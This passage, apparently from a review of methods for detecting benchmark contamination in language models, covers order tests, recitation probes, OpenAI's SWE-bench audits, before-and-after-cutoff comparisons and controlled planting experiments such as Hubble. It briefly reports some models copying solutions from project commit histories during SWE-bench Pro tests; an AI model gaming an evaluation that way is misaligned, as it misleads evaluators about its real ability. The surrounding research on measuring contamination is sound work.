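The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order was random. Many benchmark files number their items or group related ones together, and then any competent model will assign a higher probability to the original order, even if it never saw the file. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files in models that can't have seen them, either GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on medical abstracts and papers. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to 7-billion-parameter chat models from Google, Meta and Mistral and found p-values below 0.001 for several multilingual benchmarks. How strongly those results suggest that the models saw the benchmarks depends on how the makers had ordered the items. Test makers could easily remove this doubt by shuffling their items before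 publication and announcing that they did so.

The order test also detects a benchmark only if the training data included it as a file. *Excess Separability* points out that the test misses items that appeared one at a time, in another format or in other words.

### Asking the model to recite the test

An evaluator with only chat access can give a model the first half of a question and ask for the second, or hide one of the options in a multiple-choice question and ask for the missing text. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports results from the second method for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three recovered missing options much less often for newly written questions than for established benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones, probably because the options followed a pattern. Correct guesses are therefore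 evidence that a model saw the test only to the extent that it makes more of them than it would on questions it can't have seen.

An evaluator who has the weights of a base model, one that has been through pretraining but not post-training, can look for a test item without supplying any part of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes giving four such models a few solved examples and one new question, then letting them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the benchmark's next questions in order, with their answers. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options and the answer all matched word for word, apart from spacing and capitals. ERNIE leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's base model leaked 9% and 1% respectively. One of the reproduced programming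 problems included the original's misspelling "examble", which programming skill would not produce.

If every leaked item counts as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first to last among the four models. This correction penalises the model for leaked items it might have solved anyway, and misses any items it memorised but did not recite.

Recited text is evidence that a model saw the test only if the model could not have worked it out. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but the test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence of a pair can easily write the other.

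The same approach can reveal hidden grading rules. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task gives no vocal ranges, but when evaluators prompted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Its answers contained apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Another model did the counting. Some of the rules may have been good guesses, and the older model's figure gives a rough idea of how many.

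### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The best-known recall probe concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a problem that users reported in one of 12 public Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the unfixed code, and succeeds if its fix passes tests it can't see. The reports, fixes and release notes are public, and many AI developers train models on such projects.

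OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports both contamination and faulty tests. The company first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project in question, had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

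OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the reference fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could vary its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might give them away, a second judge checked the strong cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

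Those examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini, given only a task's ID, produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. It is hard to see how it could have done this without training on the fix.
- GPT-5.2 got a hint about a missing username. It wrote the two added lines correctly, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention, though it put them a few lines too high.
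- Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But these lines belonged to the old code, and the fix consisted of deleting them. Any earlier copy of Astropy would have contained them, and GPT-5's question had already revealed the purpose of the change. This proves that Claude trained on Astropy, which nobody doubted, and says little about the fix.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. It did not report how many tasks showed strong contamination, so the extent is unclear. A recall probe also cannot show how many points of a score come from memory, which is one reason evaluators also compare scores on older and newer items. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

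The faulty tests would exist even if no model had ever seen the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details missing from the task description, such as a function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description leaves out, and another 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% applies only to these tasks, which were chosen because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

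Faulty tests lower a model's score, but they can also increase the advantage a model gains from contamination. A model that has memorized the reference fix can use the function name the tests require, while a model that solves the problem from scratch may fail with a correct solution. OpenAI found evidence of this advantage. As scores near a benchmark's ceiling, further gains may therefore come disproportionately from memorization.

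OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models, it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. It withdrew the recommendation some months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, and a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

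The retraction rested on these broken tasks, and the audit reports no new contamination. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. They did this during the test, so it is not evidence that they trained on the tasks. Still, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the tasks they passed must include broken ones that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests would explain some of those passes, and copying or memory could explain others.

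### What a failed search is worth

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a long, exact and unguessable piece of the test. ERNIE recited 96% of HumanEval but only 6% of HumanEval+, which has the same problems with more tests and rewritten reference solutions. It had evidently seen most of the problems, but the strict matching rule missed them. None of the four models recited any item from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns against treating such zeros as proof of clean data.

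For a statistical method, researchers can estimate the chance of catching contamination, called its power, from items that they know to be seen or unseen. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of leaked items that a test will catch four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m).

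Here m is the number of items and e is the average difference in score between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. If e is 0.2, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56 when scores are normally distributed, about 390 items in a benchmark of 1,000 would have to be leaked before the method could be expected to detect the leak. Detecting a leak of 5% would require a benchmark of about 62,000 items. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples, so these numbers are only a guide. But many of the AUCs in the 2024 study by Duan and colleagues were lower than 0.56.

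A negative result can be useful if researchers have first measured the test's power to detect contamination. Oren and colleagues ran their order test on several open models and eight benchmarks. Outside MMLU, they found only one suspicious case, a science test in a Mistral model, and its p-value of 0.001 is borderline given how many tests they ran. They had already planted known numbers of benchmark copies in the training data of their own model, so they could argue that the open models had probably not seen most of these files more than 2 to 10 times. The order test would still have missed a model that had read each benchmark once.

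## Comparing scores on items from before and after the cutoff

Comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff can suggest whether it saw the older items and how much that helped, but neither conclusion is certain. Scores can fall after a cutoff for reasons unrelated to contamination, and a contaminated model's scores can stay level. If a model solves 60% of the older items and 40% of the newer ones, memory may explain the drop, but its effect may not be 20 points. The comparison needs only scores and dates, so it also works on models behind an API.

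### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, and none out of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues followed this up with a much larger study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024). An earlier version, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), has the detailed results. The models tested are long out of date, but the study's design is still one of the better ones.

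The study treats the training cutoff as a natural experiment. The cutoff divides problems into ones that a model could have seen and ones that it probably couldn't, although nobody assigned them at random. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had a cutoff of September 2021. The study used 6,738 Codeforces problems from before that date and 1,378 from after it. It also used 765 earlier and 72 later problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually a single number. The models wrote programs to solve the Codeforces problems, and their score was the share of test cases that the programs passed. On Project Euler they had to give the number directly.

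Neither model solved any of the 72 newer puzzles. They did solve some of the older ones, which is suspicious because people normally write a program to find these answers, and the models could not run one.

Newer problems might just be harder, so Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code repositories on GitHub. A problem with many copies online had more chances to enter the training data. If contamination raised the scores, models should do better on widely copied problems from before the cutoff, but copying should make no difference to problems from after it. The regression had the form

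pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff,

which estimates the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence separately for the two periods. The table gives the effect of GitHub presence as an odds ratio, for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Model and site | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 | 1.000 |
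| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 | No puzzles solved |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (not significant) | No puzzles solved |

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, an odds ratio of 1.045 raises that chance to 51.1%, and an odds ratio of 1.478 raises it to 59.6%. On Codeforces, the change at the cutoff was statistically significant for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Roberts and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was contaminated and drew no conclusion about GPT-3.5 Turbo.

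This is better evidence than a drop in scores. Harder problems would lower scores after the cutoff, but it's less clear why they would also remove the advantage of widely copied problems. However, the typical input in a public test case also grew from 18 characters to 38 after the cutoff, and difficulty had a weaker effect on the pass rate. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an unobserved cause. Newer problems had also had less time to be mentioned on GitHub, which makes any effect of those mentions harder to detect.

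A simpler check that looks only at dates became common. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits its 322 programming problems by date to check for contamination. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of later ones, with a similar fall in Scala (35.8% to 21.6%), and takes this as a sign of possible contamination. In OCaml and Haskell, the pass rate was low throughout and didn't fall, which the paper attributes to how little of those languages there is in training data. But when a model solves few problems in a language, its pass rate can't fall much, so the same pattern could appear if the newer problems were harder.

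Treating a drop in scores after the cutoff as evidence of contamination assumes that the older and newer items are equally hard and that the model has no legitimate reason to do better on the older ones. Two studies from 2026 show how easily this check can go wrong when those assumptions fail.

### The same papers, with and without a drop

In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the drop depends on how the test maker writes the questions. They collected mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions based on the theorems in the papers. Each question had one definite answer and required at least five steps of reasoning. After filtering and a manual check, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. The team tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Google,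 Meta and DeepSeek, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025.

On average, accuracy rose by 2.19 percentage points after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78), even though the developers had probably trained on many of the older papers. It rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B, which fell by 5.2 points in mathematics, and o3-mini, which fell by 3.5. The interval was calculated as if the 16 results were independent, but the models answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Zhang and colleagues don't know why accuracy rose, but they suggest that more of the later papers may have been trivial, which would have made the questions easier.

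They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers, removing five meaningful terms from each. On 400 papers, accuracy after the cutoff was 0.7 points lower for o4-mini, 2.3 lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 lower for Llama 4 Scout. On an earlier collection of papers, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models. The smaller drops are weak evidence individually, because with about 2,000 blanks, chance alone could easily move the gap by two points. Llama 4 Scout improved slightly on one of the measures that compare the wording of answers, but all six models' scores fell when another model judged the answers.

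A second experiment used 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that dates each problem by the contest it appeared in. GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores had dropped clearly on problems from after their training cutoffs. The team used o4-mini to rewrite each problem's story, variable names and test values while keeping the solution the same, and the clear drop disappeared.

Contamination probably contributed to the original drop, since the drop disappeared when the problems were rewritten. If the newer problems had simply been harder, their rewritten versions should have been harder too, and the drop should have remained. Unless the rewriting happened to even out the difficulty, the two models probably had some advantage that depended on the original wording of the older problems.

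Rewriting doesn't always remove a drop. On multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, it reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 7.59 points to 4.99 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 2.65 to 0.62. GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.04 to a gain of 2.81. Some drop is normal on these questions because a model without a search tool can only guess about events after its training.

Model-written questions can hide contamination even when the model is known to have trained on the source material. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the public training data of a model in the OLMo 2 family and produced both fill-in-the-blank and model-written questions about each. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much an answer would change if a given training document had counted slightly more. Among 10,000 training documents, the source paper had the most influence for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank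 questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. The first figure is unsurprising because a fill-in-the-blank question made from an abstract shares nearly all its words with the paper. The second suggests that a model can train on a paper but make little use of it when answering a reworded question. Similar scores before and after the cutoff therefore don't show that the source material was absent from training.

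### Failing the check on questions that came too late

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found the opposite error, in which models look contaminated on questions they apparently could not have seen. They studied backtests, which ask a model to "predict" past events as if from an earlier date. Their 1,646 yes-or-no questions came from the archive of ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that also records what human forecasters or betting markets predicted. The score for each question was

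score = (c − y)² − (p − y)²,

where c is the crowd's probability, p is the model's, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Each squared term is a Brier loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the crowd gives an event 60%, the model gives it 80% and it happens, the score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A positive score means that the model beat the crowd.

For each of five flagship models, Zhang and Stadie kept only questions whose outcome became known at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. They split these at the middle date and compared the model's scores on the two halves. Since every outcome came after the cutoff, a good contamination check should show no significant difference. But GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 scored significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Only MiniMax-M3 showed no significant difference, with a gap of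 0.017.

MiniMax-M3 also had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. On questions from the same period, March to July 2026, the other models' gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.015, and none was significant. The size of a gap seems to have depended mostly on how long a period the questions covered.

The claim that a model could not have seen a question depends on the developer's stated cutoff. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-5.5 is December 2025, but its EU summary mentions data collection up to February 2026. Zhang and Stadie argue that if a model's stated cutoff had been too early, its gap would not have vanished along with the others. This isn't quite convincing, because the shorter range starts in March and so leaves out any questions that GPT-5.5 might have seen in data from January or February. A later test of the same model, described below, gives a better reason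 to accept the December date.

Three things can affect a backtest score:

- **Skill** is the ability to forecast from legitimate information, which is what the test should measure.
- **Recency** is the effect of the time between the question and the cutoff. A model whose data ends in January knows more about a vote in February than about one in November. This knowledge is legitimate.
- **Leakage** is information about the outcome itself, from text written after the date from which the model is supposed to be predicting.

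Recency and leakage both make a model score better on questions from before its training cutoff, so comparing scores before and after the cutoff measures their combined effect. Recency isn't a problem in programming contests, because algorithms don't go out of date, but a gradual rise in difficulty can also make scores higher on older questions.

### Why scores alone cannot separate them

Zhang and Stadie prove that this problem has no statistical solution if the evaluator has only the backtest. Let m be the model's average loss on questions from before the cutoff, and let h, the honest loss, be what that average would have been without leakage. The inflation, h − m, is the amount by which leakage made the model look better. The proof assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1, that leakage helps on average before the cutoff, and that there is no leakage afterwards. The honest loss may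 vary with the date in any way.

1. The backtest reveals m but not h, because nobody can observe how the same model would have done on the older questions without the leaked text.
2. Choose any number t from 0 to 1, and suppose that the honest loss on the older questions was h = m + t(1 − m).
3. The inflation is then t(1 − m), which is never negative. The newer questions stay as they were, with no leakage. Both assumptions hold, and the scores are exactly the ones that the evaluator observed.
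4. At t = 0 there is no inflation, and at t = 1 it equals 1 − m. Every value in between is possible too. Nothing outside this range is, because the honest loss can't exceed 1 and the inflation can't be negative.

So the data fit any amount of inflation from 0 to 1 − m equally well. More questions would make the estimate of m more precise but would not narrow that range.

Suppose that a model's average loss is 0.15 on older questions and 0.20 on newer ones. Leakage may explain the whole difference, in which case the loss on the older questions would have been 0.20 without it. The whole difference may instead arise because the model knows less about recent events, in which case leakage had no effect. The older questions may also have been harder. If the loss on them would have been 0.23 without leakage, then leakage lowered it by 0.08, which is more than the difference of 0.05 between the two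 scores. Anyone can get a loss of 0.25 by always answering 50%. If we assume that the model would have done no worse than that without leakage, then leakage lowered its loss on the older questions by anywhere from 0 to 0.10.

The same reasoning applies to a model with equal losses on both sides, which may have no leakage or may have leakage offset by harder questions before the cutoff. It also applies to any other measure with a fixed range, such as the share of programming problems solved. This simple proof rules out a very common way of testing for contamination, because one observed number can't determine two unknown ones. An evaluator also needs information from outside the scores, such as the GitHub counts on Codeforces, although those couldn't show how many points contamination added.

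Even partial leakage can greatly reduce a model's loss. Suppose that a model would give an event a 30% probability without leakage, the event happens, and leakage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%. The loss falls from 0.49 to about 0.12, a reduction of three quarters. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the loss. For the same w, the absolute reduction is largest on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong.

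### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

An evaluator who knows a model's training cutoff can check whether its scores drop suddenly at that date. Without leakage, its scores should change gradually, because a question from 2 January isn't much harder than one from 30 December. Leakage stops at the cutoff, so a sudden drop exactly there is a sign of leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

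Here are invented monthly scores, in percent, for two models whose training data ends on 31 December.

| | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 58 | 56 | 46 | 44 | 42 |
| Model B | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 50 |

Both models would fail the usual check, because model A's average falls by 14 points after the cutoff, from 58 to 44, and model B's falls by 6. But model B loses two points every month, and its drop in January is no larger than in any other month. For model A, a line through the scores from the first three months reaches 55 at the cutoff, while a line through those from the last three starts at 47. Model A therefore drops 8 points at the cutoff, and the other 6 points of the difference between its averages come from its gradual decline.

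This estimate applies only near the cutoff. Leakage could be larger for older questions, because people keep writing about an event for months, and an event in the last week before the cutoff has had little time to get into the training data. Some outcomes from just after the cutoff are also clear beforehand, as when every poll agrees on an election. Both effects make the jump smaller, so a small jump doesn't rule out more leakage on older questions.

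Leaked outcomes can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. If most of those outcomes were "no", the model may answer "no" too often. This can lower its score more on the newer questions than on the older ones, and then the gap between the two scores overstates how much the model gained from memory.

### Comparing with a clean model

The other fix is to compare the model under test with a clean model, one that has not seen the outcomes or answers. Suppose the model under test solves 62% of the older problems and 48% of the newer ones, a drop of 14 points, while the clean model falls from 50% to 41%, a drop of 9 points. Contamination can't explain the clean model's drop, so the evaluator attributes 9 of the 14 points to other causes and estimates that contamination inflated the tested model's score on the older problems by 14 − 9 = 5 points. This method is called difference-in-differences.

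The two models can differ in ability, but a change in difficulty between the older and newer problems must change both scores by the same amount. A much weaker model usually doesn't meet this condition. If the control solves 12% of the older problems and 10% of the newer ones, its 2-point drop doesn't show how much harder the problems have become for a strong model, and the estimate rises to 14 − 2 = 12 points.

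Zhang and Stadie ran into this difficulty with real models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a training cutoff earlier than every LiveCodeBench problem they used, so it could not have trained on them, but its scores over time followed a very different pattern from GPT-4o's. Using it as the control would have implied that GPT-4o's scores were inflated by 14.5 to 16.8 points, and they rejected it. On forecasting questions, replacing a well-matched control with GPT-3.5 Turbo raised one estimate from 0.020 to 0.055.

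A good control is hard to find for a strong new model, because the closest match in ability is usually another recent model, which may have trained on the same material. Combining the two methods helps. An evaluator who measures only the jump at the tested model's cutoff can use a control that has seen some or even all of the questions, as long as the control's leakage doesn't change at that cutoff.

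### A clear result on code

Zhang and Stadie first applied the combined method to LiveCodeBench, comparing problems from up to 160 days before and after each cutoff. The control models had cutoffs in 2025, after the latest problem in the set. GPT-4o's success rate had a 9.0-point jump at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had a 9.5-point jump at its April 2024 cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump for either model at the other dates they tried.

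A general rise in difficulty can't easily explain why each model had a jump at its own cutoff. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o than for Claude. GPT-4o's jump was nearly the same with either of two controls and after an adjustment for difficulty. The same adjustment reduced Claude's jump to 7.9 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The rewriting experiment is also consistent with a real effect for GPT-4o, since its drop disappeared when the wording changed.

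The method worked less well on newer models. It found essentially nothing for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2, and an inconclusive 5.1 points for a DeepSeek model. GPT-5 had a jump of 11.9 points in the wrong direction, which would mean that seeing the problems had hurt it. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the controls, which improved on the later problems more than GPT-5 did. The comparison had clearly failed, but the same mismatch in the other direction would have looked like strong evidence of contamination.

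### Mostly null results on forecasts

Zhang and Stadie got nine null results on the forecasting questions, using two designs. In one, they looked for a jump at each model's own cutoff, with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. In the other, they compared changes in score around July 2025, with GPT-5 as the clean control. The last column below shows the smallest true effect that each test would detect 80% of the time.

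| Model | Design | Estimated leakage | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Jump | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Clean control | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Clean control | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Clean control | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Clean control | −0.031 | 0.052 |
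| MiniMax-M3 | Clean control | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the estimates is significantly above zero. Those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly below it, which again suggests an imperfect control. Before the adjustment, all five models in the second design had done better on the older questions, Qwen3.5 by 0.060. The usual check could therefore have suggested leakage in models for which a more careful one finds no significant leakage.

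But these tests would miss many leaks. When Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in their own model, 64 documents stating each outcome improved its scores by only 0.063, and four of the nine tests couldn't reliably detect an improvement that small. Models trained on months of news also probably learned something about how the events in it turned out, so some of the null results are probably missed detections.

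The choice of control matters for GPT-5.5. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 both have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have learned the same pre-December outcomes as GPT-5.5, in which case subtracting their scores would hide its leakage. Zhang and Stadie therefore also compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts can't contain leakage. With this control, the jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff was +0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

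This is fairly good evidence of leakage, though the size is uncertain. Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, compared with 339 from after it. Widening the period on each side from 90 days to 120 lowers the estimate to 0.061. The method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where none should occur, although these are below the bottom of the confidence interval. The result isn't a sign of misconduct, since OpenAI presumably trained GPT-5.5 on the news up to December because users would want that. Backtests on earlier events therefore make the model look like a better forecaster than it is.

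### When the cutoff date is wrong

Looking for a jump in scores requires knowing the true cutoff date. If the assumed date is too late, some questions in the "before" group are from after the cutoff, and the jump looks smaller than it is. If the true jump is 0.08 and half of the "before" group is misplaced this way, the evaluator would find a jump of about 0.04.

She can also check the date by moving it and seeing whether the estimate shrinks as predicted. Zhang and Stadie did this for GPT-5.5. If the only cutoff was on 1 December 2025, the jump should fall to 0.036 when the assumed date is 30 days later and to 0.007 when it is 60 days later. They found 0.037 and 0.005. Moving the date earlier worked less well. At 60 days before 1 December, the estimate was −0.017 instead of the predicted 0.042, but it was based on only 18 questions from before the assumed date. Overall, the results support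 a December cutoff for news. If OpenAI did train on data from January and February, that data apparently contained little about these events.

Some models have no single cutoff, because their sources and training stages end at different times. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's pretraining data ends in September 2025, but its post-training data runs until May 2026. A test maker who looked for a sudden change in scores at the first date would measure only how much leakage decreased then, and would miss any that continued in post-training. If leakage faded gradually between the two dates, there might be no sudden change.

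The comparison with a clean model also depends on the date, because the evaluator uses it to decide which questions the model under test can't have seen. If leakage adds 5 points to the score on the older questions and 3 to the score on the supposedly unseen ones, she will measure an inflation of only 2. This could have happened with Qwen3.5, whose documentation gives its cutoff only as 2026. The July 2025 date that Zhang and Stadie used probably falls within its training period, so their test would miss any leakage that was equally strong before and after that date. They also tried dates up to 180 days earlier or later, but they point out that those tests would miss equal leakage too.

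For a model with downloadable weights, the release date can solve part of this problem. Qwen3.5's weights became public on 24 February 2026, and Zhang and Stadie used only questions from after that date to check whether its scores and GPT-5's were changing at the same rate. An evaluator can use such questions as the "after" group and compare the model with a clean control. She can't look for a jump in scores at the release date, because the model's training data may have ended months earlier.

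## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

To know how many points a model gained from seeing a test, an evaluator has to know what the same model would have scored if it hadn't seen the test. Comparisons by date can only estimate that score, but an experimenter who trains the models herself can measure it. She trains two copies in the same way, except that she adds the test material to the training data of only one, and compares their scores.

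The researcher should also choose at random which material goes into the training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a finished model has memorised a sentence, it's hard to tell whether that is because the sentence was simple or because the training data repeated it. Benchmark questions have the same problem, since the widely copied ones may also be the easy ones. If the number of copies of each question is chosen at random, there will be easy and hard questions at every level of repetition.

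### Planting benchmarks in pretraining

Hubble is a set of open models built for experiments that control training data. The eight core models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with a clean and a contaminated version of each combination. The contaminated versions were trained on the same web text plus planted book passages, biographies and benchmark questions with their answers. Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted texts, so that they would know how many times each text appeared, and then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In total, the planted text made up only 0.016% of the larger training set.

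Zhang and Stadie used the published accuracies to calculate the effect of each dose. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged over four benchmarks (MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande).

| Copies of each question | Contaminated minus clean model, in points | Gain relative to zero copies, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.0 | +1.1 |
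| 4 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| 16 | +18.6 | +20.7 |
| 64 | +35.8 | +38.0 |
| 256 | +38.1 | +40.3 |

The gain from one copy is too small to distinguish from zero, while sixteen copies add about 21 points. The gain levels off after 64 copies, presumably because the model already gets nearly all of those questions right. The clean model's accuracy varied by at most 5.1 points between the groups, so differences in difficulty can't explain the rise.

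Some of the 2.2-point deficit at zero copies may be a real effect of contamination, although the last column treats it as a chance difference between two separately trained models. WinoGrande contains pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. The contaminated models did worse on the partner of a planted sentence than on sentences unrelated to the planted ones, apparently because they had learned the answer to the planted sentence and gave it for the partner too.

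For models of this size, contamination mostly raises the score on the exact items that leaked. The contaminated models gained almost nothing on unplanted questions from the same benchmarks, apart from small improvements on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and in some settings on HellaSwag. When Wei and colleagues planted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and then tested models on the same items as fill-in-the-gap sentences, accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. A model trained on paraphrased MMLU questions couldn't answer the originals, but models trained on paraphrased biographies could still retrieve the facts in them, so paraphrasing doesn't always prevent recall.

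The number of copies matters less than their share of the training data. With the same planted texts, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion. At 100 billion tokens, even a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the 500 billion used in the larger Hubble runs. If only the share mattered, about 480 copies of a question in Llama 3's data would have the same effect as 16 in those runs. The true number is probably lower for the biggest models, because larger models memorise from fewer copies.

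What a model remembers also depends on when in training it saw the text. In a further set of 1-billion-parameter models, texts planted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory at the end, while texts planted only in the last quarter left more than the same texts spread throughout. A benchmark that gets into midtraining or post-training therefore probably raises scores more than one seen in a web crawl early in pretraining, though the Hubble models had only pretraining and can't show this directly.

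### Twins that differ only in the outcomes

Hubble's questions have no dates, so it can't separate leakage from recency. Zhang and Stadie designed a second experiment to do that. They continued training two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters, on about 95 million tokens each. Most of this was ordinary Wikipedia text, and the rest was news-style documents about forecasting questions settled before April 2026. One copy's documents stated how each event turned out, while the other copy got the same documents with the outcomes removed.

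DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the documents, and a second DeepSeek model checked them. The second model had to be able to answer the question from the full document but not from the censored one. Zhang and Stadie dropped 115 questions that the original model already answered correctly with confidence, leaving 988. They randomly assigned each remaining question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

On questions with no documents, the twins did about equally well (a difference of −0.003 in Brier loss). One document stating the outcome lowered the loss by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. As in Hubble, the gain rose with each increase in the number of documents.

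The twin trained only on the censored documents beat the original model by 0.036 on the questions those documents covered. The stated outcomes added 0.024 on average. Background knowledge therefore helped at least as much as the leak, although some of the 0.036 may come from further training.

Zhang and Stadie also used the twins to test their search for a jump in scores at the cutoff. The informed twin showed a jump of 0.052 and the censored twin an insignificant 0.012. The method detected the leak, but the jump was about twice the true average gain of 0.024. One reason is the side effect described earlier. Because 83% of the leaked outcomes were "no", the informed twin leaned towards "no" on other questions too. This made its scores almost no worse on the older questions but 0.028 worse on the newer ones, where "yes" was more common. Leaks in ordinary web text would probably be less skewed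 towards one answer.

### Why half a leak gives most of the gain

Zhang and Stadie's rule that a partial leak removes a share w(2 − w) of the loss takes a few steps to derive. Let h be the honest forecast, the probability the model would have given without the leak, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

1. The honest loss is b = (h − y)².
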